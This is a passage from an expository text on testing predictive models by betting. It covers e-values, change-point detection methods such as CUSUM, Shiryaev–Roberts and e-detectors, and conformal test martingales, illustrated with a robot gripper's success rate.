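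The extra factor is small. As the true rate moves from 0.89 to 0.899, ln ln (1/KL) rises from 2.0 to 2.5, while 1/KL grows almost a hundredfold. The bound applies only if the possible errors include arbitrarily small ones that all approach the same member of the null hypothesis, as they usually do when the operator tests one fixed model. Even then, a test can beat the bound for a sparse set of error sizes, and the extra factor doesn't apply to a bettor with a single known alternative. Farrell proved the original version in 1964 for one-parameter families of distributions, and the new theorem doesn't require a parametric family.

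### A correction specified in advance

Operators sometimes have a good idea of what will go wrong. Suppose maintenance records show that a worn gripper multiplies the odds of failure by 2.25. The operator can apply this correction to every forecast the model makes and use the corrected forecast as the rival. A success probability of 0.9 becomes 0.8, and one of 0.95 becomes 0.894.

Choi studies the general form of this bet, in which the operator corrects the model's forecast by multiplying its probability for each outcome by a chosen weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The correction might describe a recalibrated instrument, a new laboratory protocol or a change in the mix of cases. A correction of the wrong size can still make money. If the model's forecasts are normal distributions with the right spread but the wrong centre, a proposed shift in the right direction makes money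 as long as it is less than twice the true shift.

The operator can also use the same wealth to test the correction. If the wealth falls below α, the operator can reject the claim that the corrected forecasts are exactly right, and the probability of doing so wrongly is at most α. After 100 grasps with ten failures, the robot's bettor has 0.026 units left, which is low enough to reject a true rate of 0.8 at the 5% level.

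An alarm means that the correction predicts better than the model, but it does not identify the cause. For example, a bet that the model's error bars are too narrow wins when outcomes fall far from the centre of the forecast, which may happen because the noise has increased or because the outcomes are no longer centred there.

### When the size of the error is unknown

An operator with no such information has to spread her money over several bets or learn the error from the data. Arnold and colleagues show that if she instead chooses a single bet to maximise her growth against the worst error in a broad family, her best choice is not to bet, because every bet loses against some error in the family.

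#### Mixtures

She can divide her starting unit among several rival forecasts, which amounts to averaging their e-values. If she makes ten equal shares and puts one on a forecast of 0.8, her log wealth is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, lower than if she had bet everything on that forecast. At a growth rate of 0.0444 nats per grasp, she makes up the difference in about 52 grasps.

She can also spread the unit evenly over all success rates from 0 to 1. Her forecasts then match those of the learning model with a uniform prior, which fell behind a constant forecast of 0.8 by a factor that grew roughly with the square root of the number of grasps. On the log scale, this gap is about half the logarithm of the number of grasps, or 2.3 nats after 100. The mixture therefore reaches 20 units after about 122 grasps instead of 67. If she is confident that the rate lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and spreads the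 unit only over that range, it takes about 81 grasps.

Each parameter that the bettor has to learn generally lowers log wealth by half of log t. Agrawal and colleagues show this for normally distributed data, where a mixture over all possible means divides the wealth by the square root of n + 1 after n observations. Because this reduction in log wealth grows much more slowly than the evidence, the mixture still matches the optimal detection time as α approaches zero.

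The loss from estimating parameters is serious when there are many of them. Suppose the operator fits a separate success rate to each of 20 kinds of object. After 1,000 grasps, 50 of each kind, the loss is 20 × ½ ln 50, or about 39 nats. If every true rate is 0.8, the expected gain before this loss is only 44 nats, so estimating the same rate 20 times cancels nearly all of the gain.

#### Plug-in estimates

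She can also forecast each grasp with a success rate estimated from the earlier ones, instead of holding many rivals at once. The estimate is (successes + 1)/(grasps + 2), which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts. Without them, the estimate would be 1 if the first five grasps all succeeded, and a failure on the sixth would leave her with nothing. The adjusted estimate gives her exactly the same wealth as the mixture spread evenly over all rates, so having to learn the rate reduces her wealth by the same amount.

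Arnold and colleagues trace plug-in betting to Wald's 1947 work. Their software places no bets on the first ten observations, then holds back a fraction 1/t of the wealth at step t. This protects the bettor from ruin while her estimates are poor. Choi notes that an alarm from a changing series of forecasts is evidence against the model but does not confirm any particular correction.

#### A learned rival

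The rival can be another machine-learning model trained on the same stream. In *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Ng and Ciletti propose a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) as the rival to a simpler predictor that uses only the last few steps. The transformer can pick up patterns the operator would not have thought of, but the wealth grows only once it has learned to predict better than the model under test, and later gains have to make up for its early losses.

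In *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023) train a network to maximise the log wealth its bets would have earned on the data so far. Data arrive in batches, and the network bets on each batch after training on all the earlier ones. The paper's general null hypothesis is that two streams have the same distribution. The network, g, scores each item with a number between −½ and ½, and the payoff can take the form 1 + g(item from stream A) − g(item from stream B). If the null is true, the two scores have the same expected value, so the bet is fair.

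An operator could apply this to a predictive model by drawing one simulated outcome from the model for each real outcome and using the network to tell them apart. The simulated draws add noise, but the method would work for a model that can generate video frames but can't calculate a given frame's probability. Pandeva and colleagues prove that the test eventually rejects a false null hypothesis even if the network's expected log payoff shrinks towards zero, as long as it stays above a constant times √(ln t / t).

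### Bets on the probability integral transform

A robot may predict a grip force, a travel time and the position of its arm, each with a differently shaped distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) puts these predictions on one scale. It is the model's cumulative probability at the observed value, so an outcome at the 30th percentile of the forecast has a PIT of 0.3. If the model's one-step predictions are correct, the PITs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the operator can test the model by betting that they are not.

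For outcomes such as success and failure, the cumulative probability jumps, and a random number has to fill in the gaps. Ng and Ciletti order the outcomes from least to most probable and define

u = Σ P(a) + τ P(x).

Here x is the observed outcome, the sum runs over the outcomes a that come before it in the order, and τ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Equally probable outcomes need a fixed order, or u would not be uniform. After a failed grasp, u is between 0 and 0.1, and after a success it is between 0.1 and 1. If the true success rate is 0.8, a fifth of the values fall below 0.1, instead of the tenth the model predicts.

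#### The power bet

A valid betting function on u is never negative and has a total area of 1 between 0 and 1. A simple one is

f(u) = κu^(κ−1), with κ > 0.

With κ below 1, the bet pays when u is small, so it makes money if improbable outcomes happen more often than the model predicts. With κ above 1, it makes money if they happen less often. Against the robot, the best choice is κ ≈ 0.8, which gains 0.028 nats per grasp and takes about 107 grasps. It is slower than the direct bet because its smooth curve does not match the step in the true distribution of u at 0.1. Ng and Ciletti also use a cruder bet, in which a transformer predicts whether the next u will be above or below 0.5. If the transformer learned the robot's frequencies correctly, this bet would need about 480 grasps, because most of the difference between the predicted and true distributions lies within the lower half, where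 the bet treats all values of u alike.

The power bet responds only to how often each value of u occurs, and many wrong models produce the right frequencies. For example, a model might predict 0.9 for every object when the true rates are 95% for dry objects and 85% for wet ones. If the two kinds come in equal numbers and random order, the PITs are uniform and independent, so no bet based only on PITs can grow in the long run. A bettor who can see which objects are wet and knows the two true rates would reach 20 units after about 207 grasps.

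#### A bet on serial dependence

If the dry and wet objects arrive in separate large crates, failures cluster and the values of u are no longer independent. Ng and Ciletti suggest the payoff

1 + λ(u_t − 0.5)(u_(t−s) − 0.5), with λ between 0 and 4.

The bet wins when the current value of u and the value s steps earlier lie on the same side of 0.5. The upper limit on λ keeps the payoff from going negative. This bet can detect a model that ignores a persistent influence, even when the model's overall frequencies are right. It cannot detect a wrong success rate if the grasps are independent and the values of u still average 0.5. It can also miss dependence at other lags and patterns that involve three or more steps.

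It can also be very slow. With the two crates, neighbouring values of u are so weakly correlated that even the best λ would take over 100,000 grasps to reach 20 units. Much of this weakness comes from the random number in u. A similar bet on the failures themselves would take about 8,000 grasps.

The power bet's inability to detect some errors can help with diagnosis. Ng and Ciletti argue that a learning predictor with too short a memory still eventually gets the overall frequencies right if the data-generating process does not change. For the context-tree predictors they study, a power bet that starts to win after a settling-in period would therefore suggest drift, while a bet on dependence can reveal the short memory.

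### Sequential calibration tests

Arnold and colleagues use the PIT to test whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, and likewise for every other percentile. Their null hypothesis for one-step forecasts is that each PIT is uniform given all earlier PITs.

Their main betting function is a beta density, a two-parameter curve on the interval from 0 to 1 that includes the power bet as a special case. After each observation, the software refits the curve to the past PITs and uses it for the next bet. A curve that slopes up or down exploits forecasts that are consistently too low or too high. A U-shape exploits error bars that are too narrow, and a hump exploits error bars that are too wide. For long records, they also offer a kernel estimate, which can take any shape but requires more choices and more data. In simulations,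 these tests had similar power to established tests that fix the sample size in advance.

The method's motivating example is a weather forecaster who plans to test a year of daily forecasts. If the forecasts run too high for six months and too low for the next six, the PITs for the whole year can look uniform. A sequential bettor can win enough in the first half of the year to reject the forecasts before the errors cancel out.

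Calibration is weaker than correctness. In one of the paper's examples, tomorrow's value follows a normal distribution centred on today's. The forecaster mixes this correct distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted by 1, up or down according to a coin toss. Every forecast is wrong, but the PITs are uniform and independent, so the calibration test cannot detect the error. A rival that forecasts the unshifted distribution would make money by betting against these forecasts.

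Agents that plan ahead also make predictions whose outcomes arrive several steps later. The bettor must then place new bets before earlier ones are settled, so multiplying all the payoffs together no longer gives a valid test. For forecasts h steps ahead, Arnold and colleagues split the record into h interleaved series and multiply payoffs only within each series. The operator then averages the highest wealth each series has reached. To keep the lifetime guarantee, the operator must raise the threshold by a factor of e × ln h, from 20 to about 87 for five-step forecasts.

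### Errors in rarely visited situations

Choi shows that the growth rate is an average over the situations the agent meets. Suppose the robot's model is right for most objects, but for one object in 20 the success rate is 0.8, not the predicted 0.9. A bettor who recognises these objects and bets only on them gains an average of 0.0444 nats each time the robot grasps one. Averaged over all grasps, her gain is 0.0022 nats, so exposing the error takes about 1,350 grasps instead of 67.

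Better betting cannot shorten this wait. If the objects arrive independently, the divergence between the truth and the model is itself 0.0022 nats per grasp, so the lower bound of Agrawal and colleagues applies to every valid test. The operator still needs about 67 grasps of the troublesome objects, which appear in only one grasp in 20.

A bettor who cannot tell the objects apart does far worse. She can exploit only the difference between the overall failure rate of 10.5% and the model's 10%, a divergence of 0.00014 nats, so she needs about 22,000 grasps even if she knows the exact rate. If she forecasts 0.8 for every object, her wealth shrinks because she loses more on the 95% of grasps where the model is right than she gains on the rest.

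A rare error can still be detected quickly if it is large. If the robot succeeded with the unusual objects only 10% of the time, each of those grasps would contribute 1.76 nats on average, and the lower bound would fall to 34 grasps in total, fewer than two of them with the unusual objects.

The operator can also speed up the test by choosing informative inputs, as Choi points out. If she makes the unusual objects half of what the robot handles, the expected time falls from 1,350 grasps to about 135. An agent that learns to avoid these objects slows the test, and the expected time doubles each time the agent halves how often it handles them.

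## How is a model caught that was right at first and went wrong later?

The delays calculated so far assume that the model is already wrong when the betting begins. Suppose instead that the robot succeeds with probability 0.9 on its first 1,000 grasps, as the model predicts, and that the rubber on its gripper then splits and the rate drops to 0.8. The operator has been betting on 0.8 all along. While the model is right, her log wealth changes on average by

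0.9 × ln(8/9) + 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ −0.0367

per grasp, so by grasp 1,000 she typically has about 10⁻¹⁶ units left. After the change, her log wealth rises by 0.0444 per grasp, but it has to climb 39.7 nats to reach the 5% threshold. That takes about 894 grasps, compared with 67 for a bettor who starts with a full unit at the moment of the change. If the gripper had lasted 10,000 grasps, the climb would take about 8,330.

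The test still keeps its false-alarm guarantee, but each month of good service makes it slower to detect a fault. The operator would like to open a new bet just after the rubber splits, but she doesn't know when that will be.

### Restarting the bet

One solution is to give up on a losing bet. Ewan Page's CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") dates from 1954. Write L for the payoff on the latest grasp, which is 8/9 for a success and 2 for a failure. CUSUM starts at M₀ = 0 and follows the rule

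Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1).

Whenever her wealth falls below one unit, the bettor discards it and bets a fresh unit on the next grasp. After each grasp, her wealth equals that of the most successful bet she could have started at any grasp so far.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, keeps every bet open. The bettor receives one new unit before each grasp, adds it to what she already has and bets the total:

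Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), again with M₀ = 0.

This statistic is the combined wealth of the bets started at every grasp so far. The table follows the three methods over six grasps.

| Grasp | Outcome | Single bet | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | success | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.68 |
| 3 | failure | 1.58 | 2.00 | 5.36 |
| 4 | success | 1.40 | 1.78 | 5.65 |
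| 5 | failure | 2.81 | 3.56 | 13.30 |
| 6 | failure | 5.62 | 7.11 | 28.61 |

Each fresh unit is another chance to reach 20, so neither restarting method can keep that threshold and still limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5%. Both methods instead guarantee a minimum average run length before a false alarm.

Within that framework, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts are optimal or nearly optimal. Gary Lorden proposed in 1971 to judge a detector by its worst average delay, meaning the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable time and after the least favourable earlier record. He showed that as the required run length A grows, no detector can bring this delay much below ln A / KL. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the smallest worst average delay of any detector with the same average run length. Shiryaev–Roberts does not reach that minimum. A milder criterion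 averages the delay only over runs with no alarm before the change, and Moshe Pollak showed in 1985 that a version of Shiryaev–Roberts comes very close to the minimum on this criterion when false alarms are rare.

These theorems assume independent observations, exact knowledge of the distributions before and after the change, and a threshold tuned to give exactly the required run length. The robot example meets these assumptions if the operator knows that the rate will fall from 0.9 to 0.8, but she rarely knows that much.

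### Why a threshold of A gives a run length of at least A

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, found a condition that guarantees the run length without most of those assumptions. An e-detector is a nonnegative statistic M, computed from the record so far, that satisfies

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ and every distribution in the null hypothesis. In betting terms, a bettor who receives one unit per grasp can't expect to hold more than the total she has received, whenever she stops.

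Shiryaev–Roberts satisfies the condition because each of its bets is fair. When the bettor stops, each unit she has put in is worth at most one unit in expectation, so her expected total wealth is at most the expected number of units she has put in. CUSUM also satisfies the condition, since the wealth of the best bet can't exceed the combined wealth of all the bets.

The bound on the run length follows in one step. Let N be the time when M first reaches A. If there is some chance that M never reaches A, the average run length is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise M is at least A at time N, so

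A ≤ E[M at time N] ≤ E[N].

With a threshold of 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 grasps.

For the robot with a correct model, the Shiryaev–Roberts bound is nearly tight. The average run length equals the average value of the statistic at the alarm. Only a failure can push the statistic over 1,000, and a failure takes it to less than 2 × (1,000 + 1), so the average run length is between 1,000 and 2,002 grasps. CUSUM with the same threshold has a much longer average run length, over 30,000 grasps. A CUSUM threshold of about 30 would be enough for an average run length of 1,000, but finding it requires a calculation or simulation with the exact distribution before the change.

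#### When the rate before the change is not fixed

That exact distribution is often unavailable. The operator may only be willing to claim that each grasp succeeds with probability at least 0.9, whatever the object and whatever happened on earlier grasps. If the probability on the next grasp is s, her bet has an expected payoff of

s × 8/9 + (1 − s) × 2 = 2 − (10/9)s,

which is at most 1 whenever s is at least 0.9. The run-length guarantee then holds even if the rate wanders between 0.9 and 1 and depends on the past. She couldn't tune a threshold by simulation here, because she would have to know how the rate wanders.

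The guarantee also holds when an earlier event in the record causes the change. For example, a robot might drop a heavy part and damage its own gripper, but this possibility does not affect the average time to a false alarm on an undamaged robot. Other e-processes can replace the simple bets, including universal inference and the conformal martingales that test whether the order of the observations matters.

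Lorden had already suggested turning any sequential test into a change detector by starting a new copy of the test at every step and raising an alarm when any copy rejects. His proof needed independent, identically distributed data and identical copies. Shin and colleagues show that his method is a special case of an e-detector, so it needs neither condition. They also explain that adding wealth together is faster because several bets opened around the time of the change can together reach the threshold before any one of them does.

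They tested the method on eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball results. The null hypothesis was that the team's chance of winning, given its earlier results, never exceeded 0.49, and the bets were designed to detect a rise to 0.51 or more. With a run length of at least 1,000 games, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, when LeBron James returned. When they used point margins, Shiryaev–Roberts raised an alarm in March 2015, but CUSUM with the same threshold did not until February 2016. This is a single record with a famous change, so it shows that the method runs on irregular data but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed.

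### How long the alarm takes after the change

The Shiryaev–Roberts total includes the bet that started on the first grasp after the change. The total therefore reaches A no later than that one bet would, whatever the earlier record looked like. This turns the delay of a change detector into the delay of an ordinary test that begins at the change. For independent observations after the change, Shin and colleagues bound the worst average delay by

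ln A / KL + V / KL² + 1,

where V is the variance of the log payoff and the bettor uses the correct new rate. With A = 1,000, the first term is about 156 grasps for the robot and the whole bound is 210. The robot's own payoffs give a slightly better bound. A single bet crosses the threshold with between 1,000 and 2,000 units, so its average delay is at most 172. These figures are the same whether the gripper fails after 1,000 grasps or 100,000.

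The first term shows well how the delay grows with A, but it can greatly overstate the delay itself. In a simulation by Shin and colleagues, a success rate rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and the target run length was 500, for which ln A / KL is about 309 observations. A CUSUM detector that knew the new rate and had a tuned threshold took 91 observations on average in the worst case. Their version of Shiryaev–Roberts used the untuned threshold of 500 and knew only that the new rate lay between 0.51 and 0.99, yet it was often faster than CUSUM when the change came late. The formula overstates the delay because it ignores the contribution of bets started at nearby times and uses the untuned threshold. For the robot, lowering the CUSUM threshold from 1,000 to 30 reduces the first term from 156 grasps to about 77.

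### Run length, lifetime false alarms and delay

A monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm on a perfect model, since any chance of never raising one would make the average infinite. In CUSUM, for example, the wealth resets to its starting value each time it drops below one unit, and ten failures in a row from there would bring it to 1,024. With a correct model, such a run has a probability of one in ten billion, but the robot could have one after any restart, and the number of restarts is unlimited.

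An average also does not limit how early the first false alarm might come. Saha and Ramdas (2026) show in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that, for any fixed m, an e-detector with threshold A has at most an m/A probability of raising a false alarm within m steps. To see why, suppose the bettor stops at the alarm or at step m, whichever comes first. She has then received at most m units, so her expected wealth is at most m, and in every run with an alarm she holds at least A. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm during the first 10,000 grasps can therefore set A to 200,000.

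For a limit that covers the robot's whole life, she has to stop adding money. She can divide a single unit among all possible starting times, giving the bet that starts at grasp s a share of

1 / (s(s + 1)).

The shares add up to 1, and the money for future bets is held as cash. The total is now an ordinary e-process, so by Ville's inequality a threshold of 20 keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

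However, the late bets start very small. A bet that opens at grasp 1,001 receives about a millionth of a unit, so it has to grow twenty-million-fold. The table compares the first-order delays for a drop from 0.9 to 0.8, assuming the bettor knows the new rate.

| Method and guarantee | Threshold | Change after 1,000 grasps | Change after 10,000 grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bet, 5% lifetime limit | 20 | 894 | 8,330 |
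| Restarted bets, run length of at least 1,000 | 1,000 | 156 | 156 |
| Restarted bets, 5% limit over the first 10,000 grasps | 200,000 | 275 | 275 |
| Weighted starting times, 5% lifetime limit | 20 | 379 | 482 |

Even an operator who insists on a lifetime limit should use weighted starting times instead of the single bet, because they give the same guarantee with less than half the delay.

She can choose weights that shrink more slowly. Saha and Ramdas suggest weights proportional to 1/(s(1 + ln s)²), which reduce the 379 grasps to about 328. But no choice of weights can make the delay independent of when the change happens. Suppose she wants to catch any change during the first 10,000 grasps within 100 grasps. That period contains 100 separate windows of 100 grasps. If the model is correct, the chances that the first alarm falls in each window must add up to at most 5%, so at least one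 window has a chance of 0.05% or less. For a change at the start of that window, she is in effect running a test with α = 0.0005, which needs about 171 grasps on average. Saha and Ramdas turn this argument into a theorem, which states that if a detector with a lifetime limit has to work equally well over a long period, its delay grows with the logarithm of the period's length.

The run-length guarantee avoids that cost by letting false alarms accumulate, which is tolerable only when each one is cheap to check.

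### When the size of the change is unknown

The operator can also run several detectors, each with a different rival forecast, and average their values. An average of e-detectors is an e-detector, so the threshold stays the same. Taking the highest value instead would not generally preserve the guarantee.

Averaging over rivals delays detection, as it does in ordinary tests. Shin and colleagues choose the rivals so that one of them is nearly right for every change within a stated range. The number of rivals needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest divergences, and the basketball results needed 69. For a robot whose new success rate could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.89, the first term of their delay bound for a drop to 0.8 rises from 156 grasps to about 273. That increase is a worst-case allowance. Ten equal shares, one of them on the right rate, would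 again add at most 52 grasps.

If the operator can't state a range, she can keep adding rivals suited to ever smaller changes. In Shin and colleagues' scheme, the number of rivals grows with the logarithm of the length of the record, so the computation stays manageable. The generalised likelihood ratio method instead refits the best new rate for every possible starting time. It had the longest worst-case delay in their simulation, 124 observations, and its computation per observation grows in proportion to the length of the record. Engineers often limit that computation by using only a recent window of observations, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which they don't know.

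### Gradual drift

A model can go wrong gradually, for example as rubber wears down. The false-alarm guarantees don't depend on what happens after the model goes wrong, so they hold for gradual drift as well as sudden changes. The delay bounds above don't cover gradual drift, because they assume that the new distribution stays the same after the change.

Suppose the robot's success rate falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.8 over 1,000 grasps. A bet on 0.8 breaks even when the true rate is about 0.855, so it loses money for the first 450 grasps of the decline. A bet opened at that point grows slowly at first, then faster, and reaches 1,000 units after roughly another 410 grasps. The alarm therefore comes about 865 grasps after the wear began, when the rate has already fallen to 0.81.

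A bet on 0.85, a milder alternative, does better here. It breaks even when the success rate has fallen to 0.876, about 235 grasps into the decline, and reaches 1,000 units at around grasp 780. After a sudden drop to 0.8, it would have been slower than the bet on 0.8. But if the gripper wore down to 0.86 and stayed there, the bet on 0.8 would never gain, however long the monitor ran. An operator who expects both wear and breakage can therefore average detectors for small and large errors.

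### When the starting level is unknown

So far the null hypothesis has come from the model. Sometimes the operator doesn't trust the model's 0.9 and only wants to know whether the robot's success rate, whatever it was, has changed. She then has to estimate the starting rate from the same record she is checking for a change.

#### Comparing the past with the present

A confidence sequence is a range of values, updated after each observation, that contains the true value at every step with probability at least 1 − α. For the robot, it could be all the success rates that a betting test has not yet rejected. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) first consider a detector that builds one such sequence from the start of the record and raises an alarm when the latest range no longer overlaps an earlier one. The probability that it ever raises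 a false alarm is at most α.

This detector takes longer to catch a change the longer the model was right beforehand, for much the same reason as the single bet. After T good observations and d bad ones, the overall average has moved by only d/(T + d) of the true change. The width of the range shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so the number of bad observations needed to detect the change grows roughly as √T.

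Their main method adds a backward confidence sequence, which starts at the latest observation and works backwards. After a change, the forward sequence is still near the old rate, while the backward one settles near the new rate because it starts with the new observations. The detector raises an alarm when no single rate is consistent with both sequences. Its average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, so guaranteeing an average of 1,000 requires an α just under 0.0005. The bound on its expected delay does not keep growing with T, but it applies only to runs in which the forward sequence was correct before the change.

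The comparison also suggests when the change happened, because the two sequences are furthest apart near that point. In one run that Shekhar and Ramdas show, with normally distributed data, the mean moved by 0.4 standard deviations after observation 800, and the alarm came at observation 1,264. Their estimates of the time and size of the change were accurate in their trials, but they don't prove that such estimates will be accurate.

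*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) presents a later, simpler design by the same researchers. The detector starts a new forward confidence sequence at every step and raises an alarm when no single value lies in all the sequences. This doubles the guaranteed run length to 1/α and allows dependent observations. *Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2025) adapts the detector for a learning agent and notes that the run length depends only on the confidence level, while the delay depends on how quickly the ranges narrow.

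#### Betting against every constant rate

The detectors of Saha and Ramdas again use betting. They are called "non-partitioned" because the operator doesn't have to divide the possible distributions in advance into those allowed before a change and those that count as a change. For the robot, the null hypothesis is that the success rate is constant at some unknown value. For each candidate value, the operator runs a full set of restarted bets against it and adds up their wealth. The lowest of these totals is her evidence of a change, and she raises an alarm when it reaches A.

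Suppose the rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8 after 1,000 grasps. Bets opened after the change make money against a constant rate of 0.9. They can't make money in the long run against a constant rate of 0.8, now the true rate, but bets opened at the start have already won a great deal against it. Together, the early and late bets rule out every constant rate. In their general construction, Saha and Ramdas replace each bet's current wealth with a discounted version of its highest wealth so far, so that later observations can't erase early winnings.

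If the change comes late enough, the first-order delay is again ln A / KL, the same as if the operator had known both rates. In simulations at a practical threshold, having to learn the rates lengthened the delay. With normal data, a change after 500 observations and A = 1,000, the detector took an average of 17.3 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 13.8 under the formula and 28.5 for the detector with repeated confidence sequences. For a shift of two standard deviations, the two detectors were much closer, at 5.2 and 6.3. The exact version of the betting method must store every starting time, so its computation per observation grows with the record, whereas CUSUM stores a single number.

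An early change may be impossible to detect at any cost. If the rate falls after the first grasp, the record looks almost exactly like that of a robot whose rate was always 0.8. Saha and Ramdas prove that when the starting distribution is unknown and the lifetime false-alarm limit is α, the probability of ever detecting a change after T observations is at most

(T × KL(old, new) + ln 2) / ln(1/α).

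For a robot whose success rate drops from 0.9 to 0.8 after ten grasps, with α = 0.001, this limit is about 15%. The limit doesn't apply to an operator who tests the model's own prediction of 0.9, because she can reject 0.9 without having seen any grasps from the period when it was true.

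## Can a change be detected if the model was never exactly right?

Few predictive models are exactly right. If the robot's model predicts a success rate of 0.9 and the true rate has always been 0.87, a test that bets well against the model will eventually raise an alarm, even though the gripper hasn't changed. An operator who knows her model is slightly optimistic, and has allowed for it, needs a test that raises no alarm until something changes. The tests for a constant but unknown success rate do this for yes-or-no outcomes. Conformal testing does it for prediction errors of any kind, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution.

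### A hypothesis about order

The null hypothesis is now that the prediction errors are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in every order. If the robot fails ten times in 100 grasps, the failures are equally likely to come in any order. Independent errors from the same distribution are exchangeable, whatever that distribution is. A model that is wrong in the same way every day therefore satisfies the hypothesis.

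Exchangeable errors can also depend on one another. Suppose each gripper leaves the factory with its own unknown failure rate. Early failures then make later ones more likely, because they suggest a poor gripper, but every order of the same results is still equally probable. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) cites Bruno de Finetti's theorem that, under a mild technical condition, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of this kind. Over an unlimited run, the test therefore checks whether the errors are still drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

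### From errors to ranks to bets

Suppose the robot also predicts the grip force that each object will need. After each grasp, the monitoring software computes a score, here the size of the error in newtons, and ranks it among all the scores so far. If the errors are exchangeable and there are no ties, the newest of n scores is equally likely to have any rank from largest to smallest. The conformal p-value turns the rank into a number between 0 and 1:

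pₙ = (number of larger scores + θₙ × number of scores equal to the newest) / n.

The second count includes the newest score itself, and θₙ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties and spreads each rank evenly over an interval of width 1/n. Under the null hypothesis, the p-values are uniform and independent.

The operator bets that the p-values are not uniform. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a simple betting function, (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2), with λ between 0 and 1. The bet makes money when new errors are larger than most earlier ones. With λ = 1, the payoff is 2(1 − p).

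| Grasp | Error (newtons) | Larger errors so far | θ | p-value | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.92 | 1.08 |

The wealth in the last column is a conformal test martingale. It ends close to 1, so these five errors give almost no evidence of a change, even though the fifth error is the largest.

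Angelopoulos and colleagues prove by symmetry that the p-values are independent, so multiplying the payoffs is valid. The rank of the fifth error depends on which four errors came before it, but not on their order. Under exchangeability, the rank of the fourth error depends only on that order. Knowing the fourth rank therefore doesn't help the bettor predict the fifth, and her next bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a threshold of 20 again limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5%.

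The bettor may use past p-values to choose her next bet, but not the errors themselves. If she saw that the first error was 9 newtons and knew that such errors were rare, she could bet that the second would be smaller and expect to profit even though nothing had changed. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) notes in *Betting on Moments* that a martingale that uses the full record and is fair under exchangeability must stay constant, so it can never provide evidence of a change.

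### Errors that ranks cannot reveal

If every error in the table were 10 newtons larger, the ranks and the wealth would be the same. The test therefore cannot detect constant miscalibration, however severe. It is no more likely to raise an alarm for a robot that has failed on half its grasps since its first day than for one whose model is perfect. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) notes that the same is true of a change before the first observation, because all the data then follow the new distribution.

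To catch both kinds of error, an operator can run a direct bet against the model's probabilities alongside a conformal test that uses PITs as its scores. With a threshold of 40 for each, the chance that either test ever raises an alarm is at most 5% if the model is correct. If only the direct bet raises an alarm, the model may have been wrong all along.

### Why the signal fades

The software compares each new error with all the earlier ones. As errors accumulate after a change, they make up more of the comparison, so new errors start to look ordinary.

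The robot's grasps show how much evidence this costs. Score a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and let f be the fraction of grasps so far that failed. A failure gives a p-value between 0 and about f, and a success gives one between f and 1. Once the true failure rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.2, the best possible bet on the p-values gains about

0.2 ln(0.2/f) + 0.8 ln[0.8/(1 − f)]

nats per grasp. Immediately after the change, f is 0.1 and the gain is 0.044, the same as for a direct bet against the model's 0.9. When the record holds equal numbers of grasps from before and after the change, f is 0.15 and the gain has fallen to 0.009.

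Over an unlimited future, these gains add up to only 0.0367 nats for each grasp made before the change. This figure is the divergence of the old rate from the new one, and the same divergence appears in Saha and Ramdas's limit on detecting early changes. The table is for a bettor who has one unit when the change happens and knows both rates.

| Grasps before the change | Total expected gain (nats) | Grasps after the change to reach 20 units |
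|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | never, on a typical run |
| 100 | 3.7 | 380 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 36.7 | 74 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 67 |

Fading therefore weakens detection most when the change comes early, or when the bets grow so slowly that the new errors become normal before the test raises an alarm. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) measures more generally how far the p-values depart from uniformity after a change. For yes-or-no data, *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) gives a preliminary bound on how far one conformal martingale can fall behind the likelihood ratio.

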